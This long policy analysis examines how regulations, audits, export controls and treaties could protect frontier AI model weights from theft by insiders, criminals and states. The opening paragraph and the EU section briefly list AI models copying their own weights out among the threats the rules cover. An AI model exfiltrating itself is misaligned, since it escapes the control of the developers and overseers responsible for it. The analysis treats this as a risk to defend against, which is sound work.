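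The code defines insider threats broadly, including senior managers, senior researchers, industrial spies hired as staff, and AI models that copy themselves out. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights, and some of the people on the code's list would have such access. The two may be compatible, because the code doesn't specify what level of insider access a lab has to protect against. But the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, could reasonably ask Anthropic to explain the difference.

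The European Commission lists the security measures in an appendix. A signatory keeps a register of every device and location that holds the weights, and receives an alert if someone copies them to a device it doesn't manage. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only into temporary memory. It runs background checks on anyone who might reasonably get access to unpublished weights, and periodically tests its staff's integrity. It also reviews, at least every six months, which people and programs can access the weights. These measures would make it harder for an engineer to leave with a copy.

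Several of the measures are weaker than they first appear. The code suggests limiting the rate of output but gives no figure, so a lab could comply by setting a limit too loose to delay a thief. It calls for confidential computing only "as appropriate". A lab needs outside security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, and the lab initially judges that for itself. Signatories may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The appendix does not require an isolated network.

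The security commitment stops applying once a model is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This fits the earlier estimate of a thief's gain, which shrinks to nothing as open-weight models catch up. But the code doesn't specify how to compare two models that are good at different things. In early December 2026, open-weight models were about three months behind on an index of general ability but six to seven months behind at hacking. A lab that used the general index could drop its protection several months too early for a model whose main danger was hacking.

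### What Brussels gets to see

The AI Office receives more information than the public. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the office a report on its Security Goal, its measures and how far these match guidance such as RAND's 2024 study. Only national security law can justify redactions. If Anthropic included in its European report the caveats it removed from its public list of controls, the office should be able to read them.

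However, the report isn't due until the model goes on sale, so a lab could train a model and use it for research for months before the office learned how the lab was protecting it. It is also unclear how far the act covers a model that a lab never sells, even though such a model would give a thief the longest lead.

Signatories also have to tell the office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if no one was injured. The wording fits an ordinary theft a little awkwardly, since it refers to breaches that the model's involvement "led to", directly or indirectly. But it explicitly includes exfiltration of weights, which the code's glossary defines as access or transfer by the model itself or by "an unauthorised actor". In the example where labs detect half of all thefts, the office would hear about half of all thefts if every affected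 lab followed the code, compared with one in 40 under California's law.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order a company to reduce risks and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €10 billion, that is €300 million. Even a one-in-ten chance of the full fine would have an expected cost of €30 million, more than the $20 million saving in the Californian example.

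A one-in-ten chance may be optimistic. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate for its workload. The study recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Few of them are likely to be experts in preventing espionage.

The most useful words in the code for protection against states are "other expected threat actors". Anthropic has written that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, so it would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect them. The AI Office could then insist that the company include them in its Security Goal. But Anthropic also maintains that no frontier developer can stop states using new chains of zero-days. If that is right, the office would have to accept the risk or keep the best models off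 the European market until someone builds better protection, and neither choice would make the weights in an American data centre harder to steal in the meantime.

### What Washington asks for

The federal government once required more. President Biden's 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* made developers of the most powerful models report how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

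Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on cooperation. Its stated policy includes protecting "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs agencies to harden the government's own systems and to work with companies on AI security. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* notes that the order rules out compulsory licensing.

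The order also set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a condition that this access be subject to "appropriate" requirements, including on cybersecurity and insider risk. This condition is sensible because each government tester with access is another person a spy could recruit. Testers who use the model through an API add little risk to the weights, but if the government receives its own copy, the weights are only as secure as the less protected copy.

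Outsiders can't check whether the framework also calls for labs to improve their own security. The administration reportedly completed it in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

In the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to develop physical security and cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys, with theft among the risks to address. Such requirements bind only labs that sign contracts containing them, but a customer can insist on measures that legislators would hesitate to impose on a whole industry. Defence contractors already accept background checks and closed rooms in order to do secret work. A lab that had to protect a military version of its model to SL4 might find it easier to protect its other models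 in the same way, although it could also build a separate, well-guarded site for the military version and leave its other security unchanged.

### Export law binds people who ask permission

Export controls forbid sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. They work on companies that have something to lose and will apply for a licence, which a thief won't do. A lab generally doesn't break export law when someone steals its weights, so the law gives it little reason to secure them better.

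In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department added model weights to its export control list for the first time. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless their weights were published. An American lab would have needed a licence to send covered weights to a data centre in most countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

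The rule would have had some use after a theft. A thief who sent listed weights abroad without a licence would have committed an export crime as well as stealing a trade secret. Prosecutors would not have had to prove that the thief intended to help a foreign government, the point on which the espionage charges against Ding failed. The rule might have deterred an engineer in California, but it would not have deterred an intelligence officer working from another country.

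The Commerce Department did use export law against a lab in June 2026, but to control who could use its models. It forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June and let them return on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Later that month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a few organisations that the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

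During the ban, Anthropic's weights stayed on the same servers behind the same defences. The ban could have slowed distillation, but by closing off that easier option, it may also have made stealing the weights slightly more tempting.

Critics objected mainly to how the government had acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called this method "arbitrary". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme had become compulsory licensing in practice. If so, the government has a strong means of improving weight security, since it could block a model's release until the lab met a given security standard. But a lab can only prepare for such a condition if it knows the standard in advance, and the administration has not published one.

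### Where a licence can improve security

Licence conditions are the part of export law most likely to stop a thief. A lab that wants to run its model in a foreign data centre, closer to customers, has a reason to accept them. The government could require a low cap on outbound data, vetted staff and regular inspections at that site. It could also let foreign companies buy large numbers of American chips only if they protected any weights stored on them. The January 2025 rule included a version of this, offering foreign data centre operators easier access to chips if they met security standards.

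The conditions would protect only the copies they covered. If a lab keeps its weights at three sites, two in the United States and one abroad, and each has an independent 5% yearly risk of theft, the chance of theft from at least one site is about 14% a year. A licence that halved the risk at the foreign site would reduce the total to about 12%. The benefit would be smaller if a thief could choose between the sites, because the thief would avoid the one with the licence.

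American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. If the government listed weights again and applied this rule to them, a lab would have to know which of its foreign employees could read them. Many labs employ a lot of foreign researchers, so this could force them to cut access and keep better records. It would be a crude way of finding spies, since it would restrict employees because of their citizenship and would miss any Americans who were spying.

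### Chips and the Chinese list

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the limits several times. These controls affect what a thief can do with a stolen model file, but they don't protect a lab's servers.

How much chip controls help depends on what the thief does with the stolen model. One copy of a two-terabyte model needs about 16 chips, which a smuggler could easily move or a thief could rent through a company in a third country. The controls will therefore not stop a crime syndicate or a spy agency from using a stolen model to attack selected targets. Running 10,000 copies to speed up AI research would take 160,000 chips, plus more for the experiments. China has some large clusters, but any chips it used for the stolen model would be unavailable for training its own. The controls therefore reduce the harm from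 the most ambitious kind of theft, and they may also discourage it.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers running a restricted model on computers abroad but not offering access to it through a website or an API. It exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

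Like American export law, the Chinese list binds the country's own companies, not foreign spies. But it could make stolen American weights more valuable. Chinese labs publish many of the best open-weight models, and a thief's lead lasts only until one of them matches the stolen model. If licensing delayed that model's release by two months, a thief's six-month lead at hacking would grow to eight months. The draft promises a simpler procedure for open-source exports, so the delay may be shorter.

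### Which attackers the rules address

In the table, a rule addresses a grade of attacker if following it would probably make it harder for such attackers to steal from a lab. The table leaves out trade-secret law, which punishes thieves but sets no security standard for labs. None of the rules in the table would require a lab to withstand an OC5 operation.

| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Who checks | Highest penalty | Attacker it could plausibly address |
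|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No inspector; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | Whichever grade the lab has promised to stop, so OC3 at best for labs like Anthropic |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, starts 1 January 2027 | New state office; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | As in California, unless the new office writes stricter rules |
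| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | EU AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue | OC3, including insiders; OC4 only if the AI Office insists |
| June 2026 executive order | Yes, but voluntary for labs | Federal agencies, on unpublished terms | None for staying out | None that outsiders can confirm |
| Pentagon purchasing requirements | Only where a contract includes them | The Pentagon | Loss of the contract | OC3, and possibly OC4, for the systems a contract covers |
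| January 2025 rule on weights | No, withdrawn | Nobody | None | None now; at most it would have deterred some insiders |
| June 2026 order against Anthropic | No, models restored on 1 July | Commerce Department | Penalties under export law | None, because it restricted customers |
| US chip controls | Yes | Commerce Department | Prison and fines | No grade at the point of theft; they limit large-scale use by states |
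| China's draft export list | Draft, with advance registration | China's commerce ministry | Not settled | None for weights held by American labs |

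## Choosing and enforcing a security rule

No current rule requires a lab to withstand a foreign intelligence service. Anne Neuberger told the *Financial Times* that labs should be required to do more, but in Mehta's account she doesn't say what the requirement should be. Legislators have five main options. They can make labs report on their security and on thefts, impose a general duty of reasonable security, set a fixed level such as SL4, make labs pay for the harm a stolen model does, or have the government guard the weights.

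### Reporting duties

Congress could introduce reporting duties quickly, because it could copy the format from California or the EU. Khan (2026) makes this point in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would require developers to report unauthorised access to their weights, or theft of them, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Anthropic (2026) proposed a 15-day limit in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. Unlike California's law, both proposals cover thefts that injure nobody. The bill had not advanced beyond a House committee by September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

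Reporting a theft helps the government respond, though it doesn't prevent the theft. A thief may need about a month to get a stolen model running, so a government that hears of the theft within three days could warn banks and other likely targets before the first attack. The government would also need evidence of how the thief got in. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve forensic records after certain incidents, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

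The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), Kirsten Gillibrand's bill covering Pentagon contractors, also counts attempted thefts and serious weaknesses as incidents. Estimates of theft now lack a count of attempts, which these reports would supply. But a broad definition can produce more reports than anyone can read, and a vague one can delay the scheme. Khan notes that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and that four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

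### Reasonable security or a fixed level

Anthropic's framework would also require large developers to run a security programme covering weights, computing systems, partners' access and internal development. The programme would have to resist outsiders and insiders and be "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Developers would describe it publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request. They would run regular penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness the testers found and whether the developer had fixed them.

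This is the most detailed security proposal from a lab, but its enforcement is weak. Anthropic lists a ban on lying about compliance and fines for failing to run evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, but no fine for inadequate security. It also doesn't include a failed penetration test as grounds in its options for blocking a dangerous model.

There is wide agreement that labs should protect their model weights, but much less on how strong that protection should be. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found security measures, such as protection of model weights, in nearly all the state and international frameworks it compared. OpenAI's proposal on weights is a single sentence calling for protection against hackers and insiders.

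A general duty can tighten as attacks improve, without a new law each time. Its drawback is that courts and regulators usually judge what is reasonable partly by what other companies do. If no frontier developer can stop state attackers, as Anthropic maintains, a lab that fails to stop them looks no worse than its competitors. Courts can still find a whole industry's practice inadequate. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none. But a lab would learn whether its security was reasonable only after a theft and years of litigation.

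With a fixed level, the law or an agency would name the attacker a lab must be able to stop, for example OC4 for any model above a capability threshold. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write minimum requirements for labs' frameworks, which must cover the security of weights, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Those requirements could name the attacker. Naming the attacker is better than listing measures, because measures go out of date. But it works only if someone can test whether the lab would stop that attacker, and RAND's experts disagreed deeply about what would stop a state.

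The threshold is also hard to set, because a lab has to start preparing before it knows what the model can do. A sensible rule would therefore use the size of the training run to decide who must prepare, and the finished model's abilities to decide how strictly the lab must guard it. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models will fall outside the law. Anthropic suggests adding a capability threshold for this reason.

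A regulator could also make good security a condition of release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would let developers release advanced models only if they joined an Energy Department evaluation programme. Losing a release would hurt a lab more than most fines. But the condition would not protect a model the lab never meant to release, and stealing that kind of model gives a thief the longest lead.

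### Making labs pay for a theft

Under a liability rule, people harmed by a stolen model could sue the lab that lost it. The government would not have to decide which security measures are worth the money, because each lab would weigh the cost of the measures against the damages it might owe. Insurers might also demand better security before covering a lab.

Liability would be a weak incentive because most of the harm would never reach a court. Suppose a stolen model does $10 billion of harm. At the earlier estimate of a 15% yearly chance of theft by a state, the expected harm is $1.5 billion a year. If one such theft in ten becomes public, and victims can trace the harm to the model in a fifth of those cases, the labs can expect to pay only $30 million a year, or 2% of the harm. Liability would give labs more reason to guard against criminals, whose thefts are more likely to become known.

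OpenAI says liability laws should contain no "blanket safe harbors", and Anthropic agrees that following federal rules shouldn't make a lab immune. Khan points out that OpenAI's proposal leaves out what a court would need to know: how careful the lab had to be, who can sue, and whether following the rules is a full defence or only evidence of care.

### Government briefings, guards and sites

Brianna Rosen argues that labs would benefit from classified threat assessments and the government's security expertise, according to Mehta. A November report on Chinese AI models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also recommended sharing threat information. Sharing it would cost little and could start within months. If an intelligence agency warned a lab that spies had compromised one of the lab's suppliers, the lab could cut that supplier off the same day. But the lab needs staff with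 security clearances to receive the warning, and the agency may withhold it to protect a source.

Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade and used to work on security at Anthropic, thinks market incentives might get labs to SL3 and perhaps SL4, but not to SL5 (*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, 2024). Ladish guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, so a company that paid for it alone would fall behind. The paper proposes a partnership in which the government might secure the data centres, screen the staff and test the defences. Ladish would not hand all security over to the government, because hackers have breached the NSA and FBI too, and the best defensive engineers mostly work for technology companies, which pay more.

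Government involvement can also create new targets for theft. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the NSA their model weights, and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The NSA would learn early what a new model could do, but foreign intelligence services would have another copy to try to steal.

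The table gives rough judgements of how far each instrument could go if legislators acted in early 2027.

| Instrument | Attackers it could plausibly stop | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | None directly | Within a year |
| Reasonable security | OC3, including many insiders | One to two years, longer if courts have to define it |
| Fixed level of SL4 | Most OC4 operations | About 2029 |
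| Liability | OC3 at best | Several years, after the first judgments |
| Classified briefings | The particular state operations that the government knows about | Months |
| Government-guarded sites | OC4, and many OC5 operations if built to SL5 | Guards and vetting in a year or two; SL5 in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest |

### Who inspects, and what a test attack can prove

Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor could see all the records, systems and staff it reasonably needed, though the developer could require the auditor to work on site and take no copies. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months.

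Khan objects that the lab chooses and pays its own auditor, and that few people are yet qualified to do the job. Khan suggests that government assessors might be quicker to set up and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs. But the assessors would have to recruit from the labs they inspect, because most of the expertise is there. Anthropic suggests pooling the money for evaluators and assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases. Another bill would have Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, audit the protection of weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

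King & Spalding reports that leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. The proposal may appeal to people who distrust government regulators. Such a body could hire experts faster than a government agency, but the labs would strongly influence the standard they had to meet.

An audit of documents shows only what a lab meant to do, so an agency could also run test attacks to see what happens when someone tries to steal the model. To test SL3, it could give a team the time and $1 million budget of an OC3 attacker and have the team try to steal a dummy file, as in the detection tests suggested earlier. The agency would record whether the team got in, whether it reached the file, how much of the file it got out, and when the lab noticed.

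A single failed attack is weak evidence that a lab is secure, though. To be 95% confident from complete attacks alone that a lab meets Dean's 95% standard, an agency would have to see it defeat 59 in a row. If each test took two months and cost $1 million, running them one after another would take almost ten years and cost $59 million.

Testing each stage separately is cheaper than running complete attacks. If testers got into the network 30% of the time, reached the weights from there 30% of the time, and got the data out 50% of the time, a full theft would succeed about 4.5% of the time. The agency could run many short tests, starting some partway through by giving the testers an employee's account. It would still need a few complete attacks, because multiplying the rates is only accurate if success at one stage doesn't make the next easier.

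Tests for SL4 and SL5 need better attackers than commercial testers. Ladish thinks state hackers are much more capable than the best commercial testers, who also can't legally plant a spy at the lab or tamper with another company's software. The law could authorise intelligence agencies to do some of this under supervision. Otherwise, testers have to assume that a spy already works at the lab. Anthropic supports trials of test attacks run by or with government agencies as the field matures. But it would have labs report only the categories of weakness found, so an agency couldn't tell from the report how close the testers came to the weights.

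### Compliance on paper

A lab can pass an audit by having the right documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels so that readers know how much an audit proves. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. They can rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. An audit in 2027 could therefore catch a careless lab but might miss one that was hiding something.

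Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, and an "auditor of auditors" that could disqualify firms that do poor work. The FRONTIER Act includes some of these measures. It forbids labs from making an auditor's pay depend on the result and lets the Under Secretary revoke a verifier's licence.

The bill's annual audit checks only whether the lab followed its own framework. As in California, a lab that promises little can comply with weak security, so the bill's effect on security depends heavily on the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. The licensed verifiers do judge whether the protection is adequate, but they do so by weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, so they could approve a badly guarded model because it was very useful.

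### Vetting staff

Test attacks can't show whether an engineer is working for a foreign government. Ladish notes that hiring laws limit what companies can ask applicants. A new law could let the government check people in specified jobs, such as those who can copy weights, against classified records. The government would tell the lab only whether each person had passed. The law should also let rejected applicants appeal, since a mistake could end a career.

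Keeping vetting files with the government wouldn't make them safe. Ladish recounts that Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the American government's personnel office, including forms on which people disclosed debts, relationships and foreign contacts. A lab that used the copy of the clearance form in the draft SL5 standard would hold the same kind of blackmail material about its staff. The law should limit how much information vetters collect and how long they keep it.

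### What defence contracting shows

American defence contractors have worked under security rules for decades, and China still stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter. According to Ladish, the intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion. The intruders broke into less secure companies among the many working on the aircraft, then used that access to reach others.

A security rule protects only the organisations it covers. If 50 suppliers each hold valuable plans and each has an independent 3% yearly risk of a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in is 78% a year. A rule that bound only the frontier labs would leave a similar risk at cloud companies, outside evaluators and data-labelling firms. Anthropic's framework would partly address this by requiring evaluators and others with privileged access to protect that access properly.

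China's theft of the aircraft plans doesn't show that regulation is useless, because nobody knows how much China would have taken without rules. The Pentagon also had no independent security certification program in force at the time. Its current one, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), became final only in autumn 2025. In addition, a lab can keep its weights on a small number of servers, while an aircraft maker has to send plans to its suppliers. But China still had to build an aircraft from the plans, whereas a thief can run a stolen model within weeks.

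CMMC is a better guide to how long regulation takes. It began with a provision in the defence authorisation act for 2020, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). It took nearly six years to take effect, and many contractors still weren't ready. If a rule on weights passed in January 2027 and took as long, it wouldn't take effect until late 2032.

The AI security requirements that Congress ordered in the 2026 defence act will build on CMMC. According to Crowell & Moring, the requirements will cover weights, source code and algorithms, and the most capable systems should get protection in line with that of national security systems. This comes closer to mandating a high level of security than any of the bills described above. But the act sets no deadline, and the Pentagon must weigh the benefits of security against slower AI development.

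Defence contracting also shows how to punish companies that only claim to comply. During 2025 the Justice Department reached a series of settlements with companies that had accepted security terms without doing the work to meet them, according to Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*. The department relied on the False Claims Act, which lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. This gives an engineer a reason to report a control that exists only on paper. The act applies only when the government is paying, so a general rule for labs would need its own reward for whistleblowers.

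### One rule from threshold to penalty

Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act on 1 January 2027 and the Under Secretary uses it to set a security level. Suppose also that a lab has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and that over the past three years it has earned $2 billion in revenue and spent $6 billion on AI development. The lab qualifies as a "large" developer because it exceeds the bill's three-year thresholds of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. It falls below the top tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, so it needs an auditor but not a licensed verifier.

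By the end of June 2027, the Under Secretary publishes the minimum requirements. Every large developer must be able to stop OC3 attackers, including insiders, from stealing its weights from any site that holds them. By 2029, it must also be able to stop OC4 attackers from stealing any model that is clearly better than open-weight models at hacking, breaking codes or automating AI research. The bill doesn't specify these levels, but the Under Secretary could plausibly use it to set them.

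The lab publishes its framework by January 2028 and promises that two people must approve any copying of weights. The auditor asks for access records from every site. For 200 days, a single technician at one rented data centre has been able to copy the weights alone, because adding the second approval would have cost $20 million in new equipment and staff.

The bill allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so the lab could owe up to $200 million. If courts imposed the full amount, the lab could expect to lose money by leaving out the measure once its chance of being caught passed one in ten. If they imposed a tenth of the maximum, the penalty would only equal what the lab had saved, even if it were certain to be caught. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the lab to fix the fault, which may matter more than the money.

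If the lab finds that someone has used the gap to take the weights, it must report the theft within 72 hours. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the lab's use of a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Poor security alone might not meet that standard. A legislator could add a power to move a model to a safer site, or to take it offline, after the lab fails a test attack.

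### Objections and replies

The usual complaint is that security slows research. At the 10% slowdown assumed earlier for SL5, American labs would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. If they are six months ahead of China and a theft would wipe out that lead, a 15% yearly risk of theft means they lose 0.9 months a year on average. Even a rule that removed the whole risk would then lose more progress than it saved. With a 12-month lead, it would save 1.8 months a year and be worth having. These figures leave out the harm a thief could do by hacking or breaking codes, which strengthens the case for the rule. They also support applying SL4 only to models well ahead of what anyone can download.

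Strict rules may also favour large firms. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up reaches the frontier. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company that only just meets the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold would pay about 15% of its AI budget, but one that only just reaches the top tier would pay 1.5%. If small firms were exempt and one of them trained an outstanding model, thieves would have an easy target. The government would do better to subsidise test attacks or let small labs rent space at a secure site.

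The concern about secrecy is harder to answer. A lab that seals off its models also keeps out independent researchers, and it can use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing findings. The FRONTIER Act requires labs to justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary the full text, but a separate clause on audit reports gives the Under Secretary only a redacted copy, even on request. Since labs may redact cybersecurity details, the Under Secretary, who is in charge of AI security, might not see what the auditor found about the weights. Congress should correct this before passing the bill. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on site, which would keep some outside scrutiny without releasing the details.

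Some people fear concentrated power more than theft. Ladish argues that fewer, larger projects would be easier to defend, but is "quite worried" about a government having sole control of such a powerful technology. If five labs merged into one, a single mistake or abuse would affect everything. The government could help protect a lab without controlling its model by providing the guards and vetting while the lab kept the cryptographic keys, so that neither could copy the weights alone. The FRONTIER Act also limits the government by making its emergency orders expire after 90 days unless renewed and by letting labs challenge them in court.

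An American rule would do little about labs elsewhere. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, estimates that the best Chinese models, which anyone can download, are roughly six months to a year behind the leading American ones. Better security at American labs would therefore only delay the spread of dangerous abilities. The FRONTIER Act formally covers any developer that does business in the United States, but an American auditor is unlikely to get into a data centre in Beijing, and a duty to guard secret weights doesn't help when the developer publishes them. If a lab in a third country trained a model as good as the best American ones and guarded it less well, thieves would target that lab instead.

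## Judging whether a treaty would help

A treaty might reach the foreign spies and labs that American law can't. Governments could easily promise not to steal each other's models, but it would be very hard to check whether they kept that promise. They could instead agree to limit how capable a model anyone may train or deploy. Inspectors could check much of the compliance with a training limit, but a state could get around the limit by stealing a model that someone else had trained.

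### The promise China and the United States made in 2015

The nearest precedent for a ban on stealing models is an understanding that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015. The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) records that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The two countries also agreed to help investigate each other's cybercrime complaints, hold talks twice a year and set up a hotline. The understanding was a political commitment with no inspections or penalties. Two months later, the G20 countries adopted nearly the same wording.

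The promise covered only "cyber-enabled" theft, so it left out an employee who carries files out of the building. It also left out spying for national security, which *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021) explains the United States regarded as acceptable. Neither leader said where commercial hacking ended and security hacking began. An intelligence service that stole Mythos Preview to look for flaws in foreign networks would arguably have kept the promise. If it then gave the weights to a Chinese company to help the company win customers, it would have broken the promise, though the victim would see the same intrusion in both cases.

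Successful break-ins by suspected Chinese hacking groups fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to figures from the security company FireEye reported in FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). For *Redline Drawn* (2016), FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought at the time that China appeared to be keeping its word.

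It is hard to credit the promise for the fall in hacking, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye pointed to other causes: Xi was reorganising the army and bringing its hackers under central control, security companies had exposed Chinese operations in detail, and American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers in May 2014. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, adds that some of the earlier hacking may have been "moonlighting" by army units, which Xi's anti-corruption campaign would have stopped anyway. American pressure probably mattered too. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat* that Beijing sent a senior official to negotiate after news reports that Washington was ready to impose sanctions, which would have overshadowed Xi's visit.

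The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Segal and Laskai think Beijing may have been moving commercial spying from the army's easily detected hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security. FireEye saw about 70 break-ins in April 2014 and about five in May 2016. If it detected half of all break-ins in the first month and a quarter in the second, the true number fell from about 140 to about 20. If it detected only one in twenty in the second month, the true number fell only to about 100.

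By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its 2015 promise, though not all agreed. In April CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) found fairly little evidence of intrusions that blatantly broke its terms. Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's top cyber diplomat, told Inside Cybersecurity that an official trade report alleging a breach had not clearly shown one. In November Rob Joyce of the NSA said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, but also that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post. A month later prosecutors charged two hackers with breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and through them into clients in at least a dozen countries. Prosecutors alleged that the two had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein called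 this a violation of the 2015 commitment (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). Britain's foreign secretary said it also violated China's promises to Britain and the G20, according to The Jakarta Post (2018).

My reading of the record, put in the plainest terms, would be that pressure bought a few quieter years.

A fall in the number of attempted thefts helps an AI lab less than it helps most companies, because a thief needs to steal the model's weights only once. Suppose an intelligence service makes 20 attempts a year on a lab's weights, each with a 1% chance of success. The yearly risk of theft is about 18%. Cutting the number of attempts by 90% would lower the risk to about 2%, but if better hackers made the two remaining attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the risk would still be about 10%.

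### How international law treats spying

No general treaty forbids espionage in peacetime. Almost every state punishes people who spy on it, and many of those states spy on others. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of legal experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations, concluded that cyber espionage by a state is not unlawful in itself, although the method may be. A state may violate another country's sovereignty if its agent breaks into a data centre there or its malware wrecks a lab's servers. Quietly copying a file from abroad is much harder to call unlawful, and lawyers disagree about whether it is.

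International courts have barely addressed the question. Timor-Leste accused Australia of bugging the Timorese cabinet room during negotiations over oil and gas, and in 2013 Australian agents seized documents from a lawyer acting for Timor-Leste in the dispute. The International Court of Justice ordered Australia to keep the documents sealed and to stop interfering with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. Australia later returned the documents and the case ended, so the court never ruled on the spying.

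A treaty against stealing models would therefore create a new duty. If a state broke it, the victim could respond with proportionate countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending its own obligations to the thief. But it would first have to identify the thief.

### Why a ban on theft is hard to verify

A breach of a treaty against model theft would be hard to verify, because a stolen model is only a copy of a file and inspectors can't count copies as they count missiles. The victim would have to show that someone copied the weights and that a government was responsible. If the treaty used wording like that of the 2015 US-China agreement on cyber theft, the victim would also have to show that the purpose was commercial. The best evidence might come from a spy or an intercepted message, which the victim would not want to reveal. Searching the accused country's intelligence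 agencies for the file would settle the matter, but no major power would allow it.

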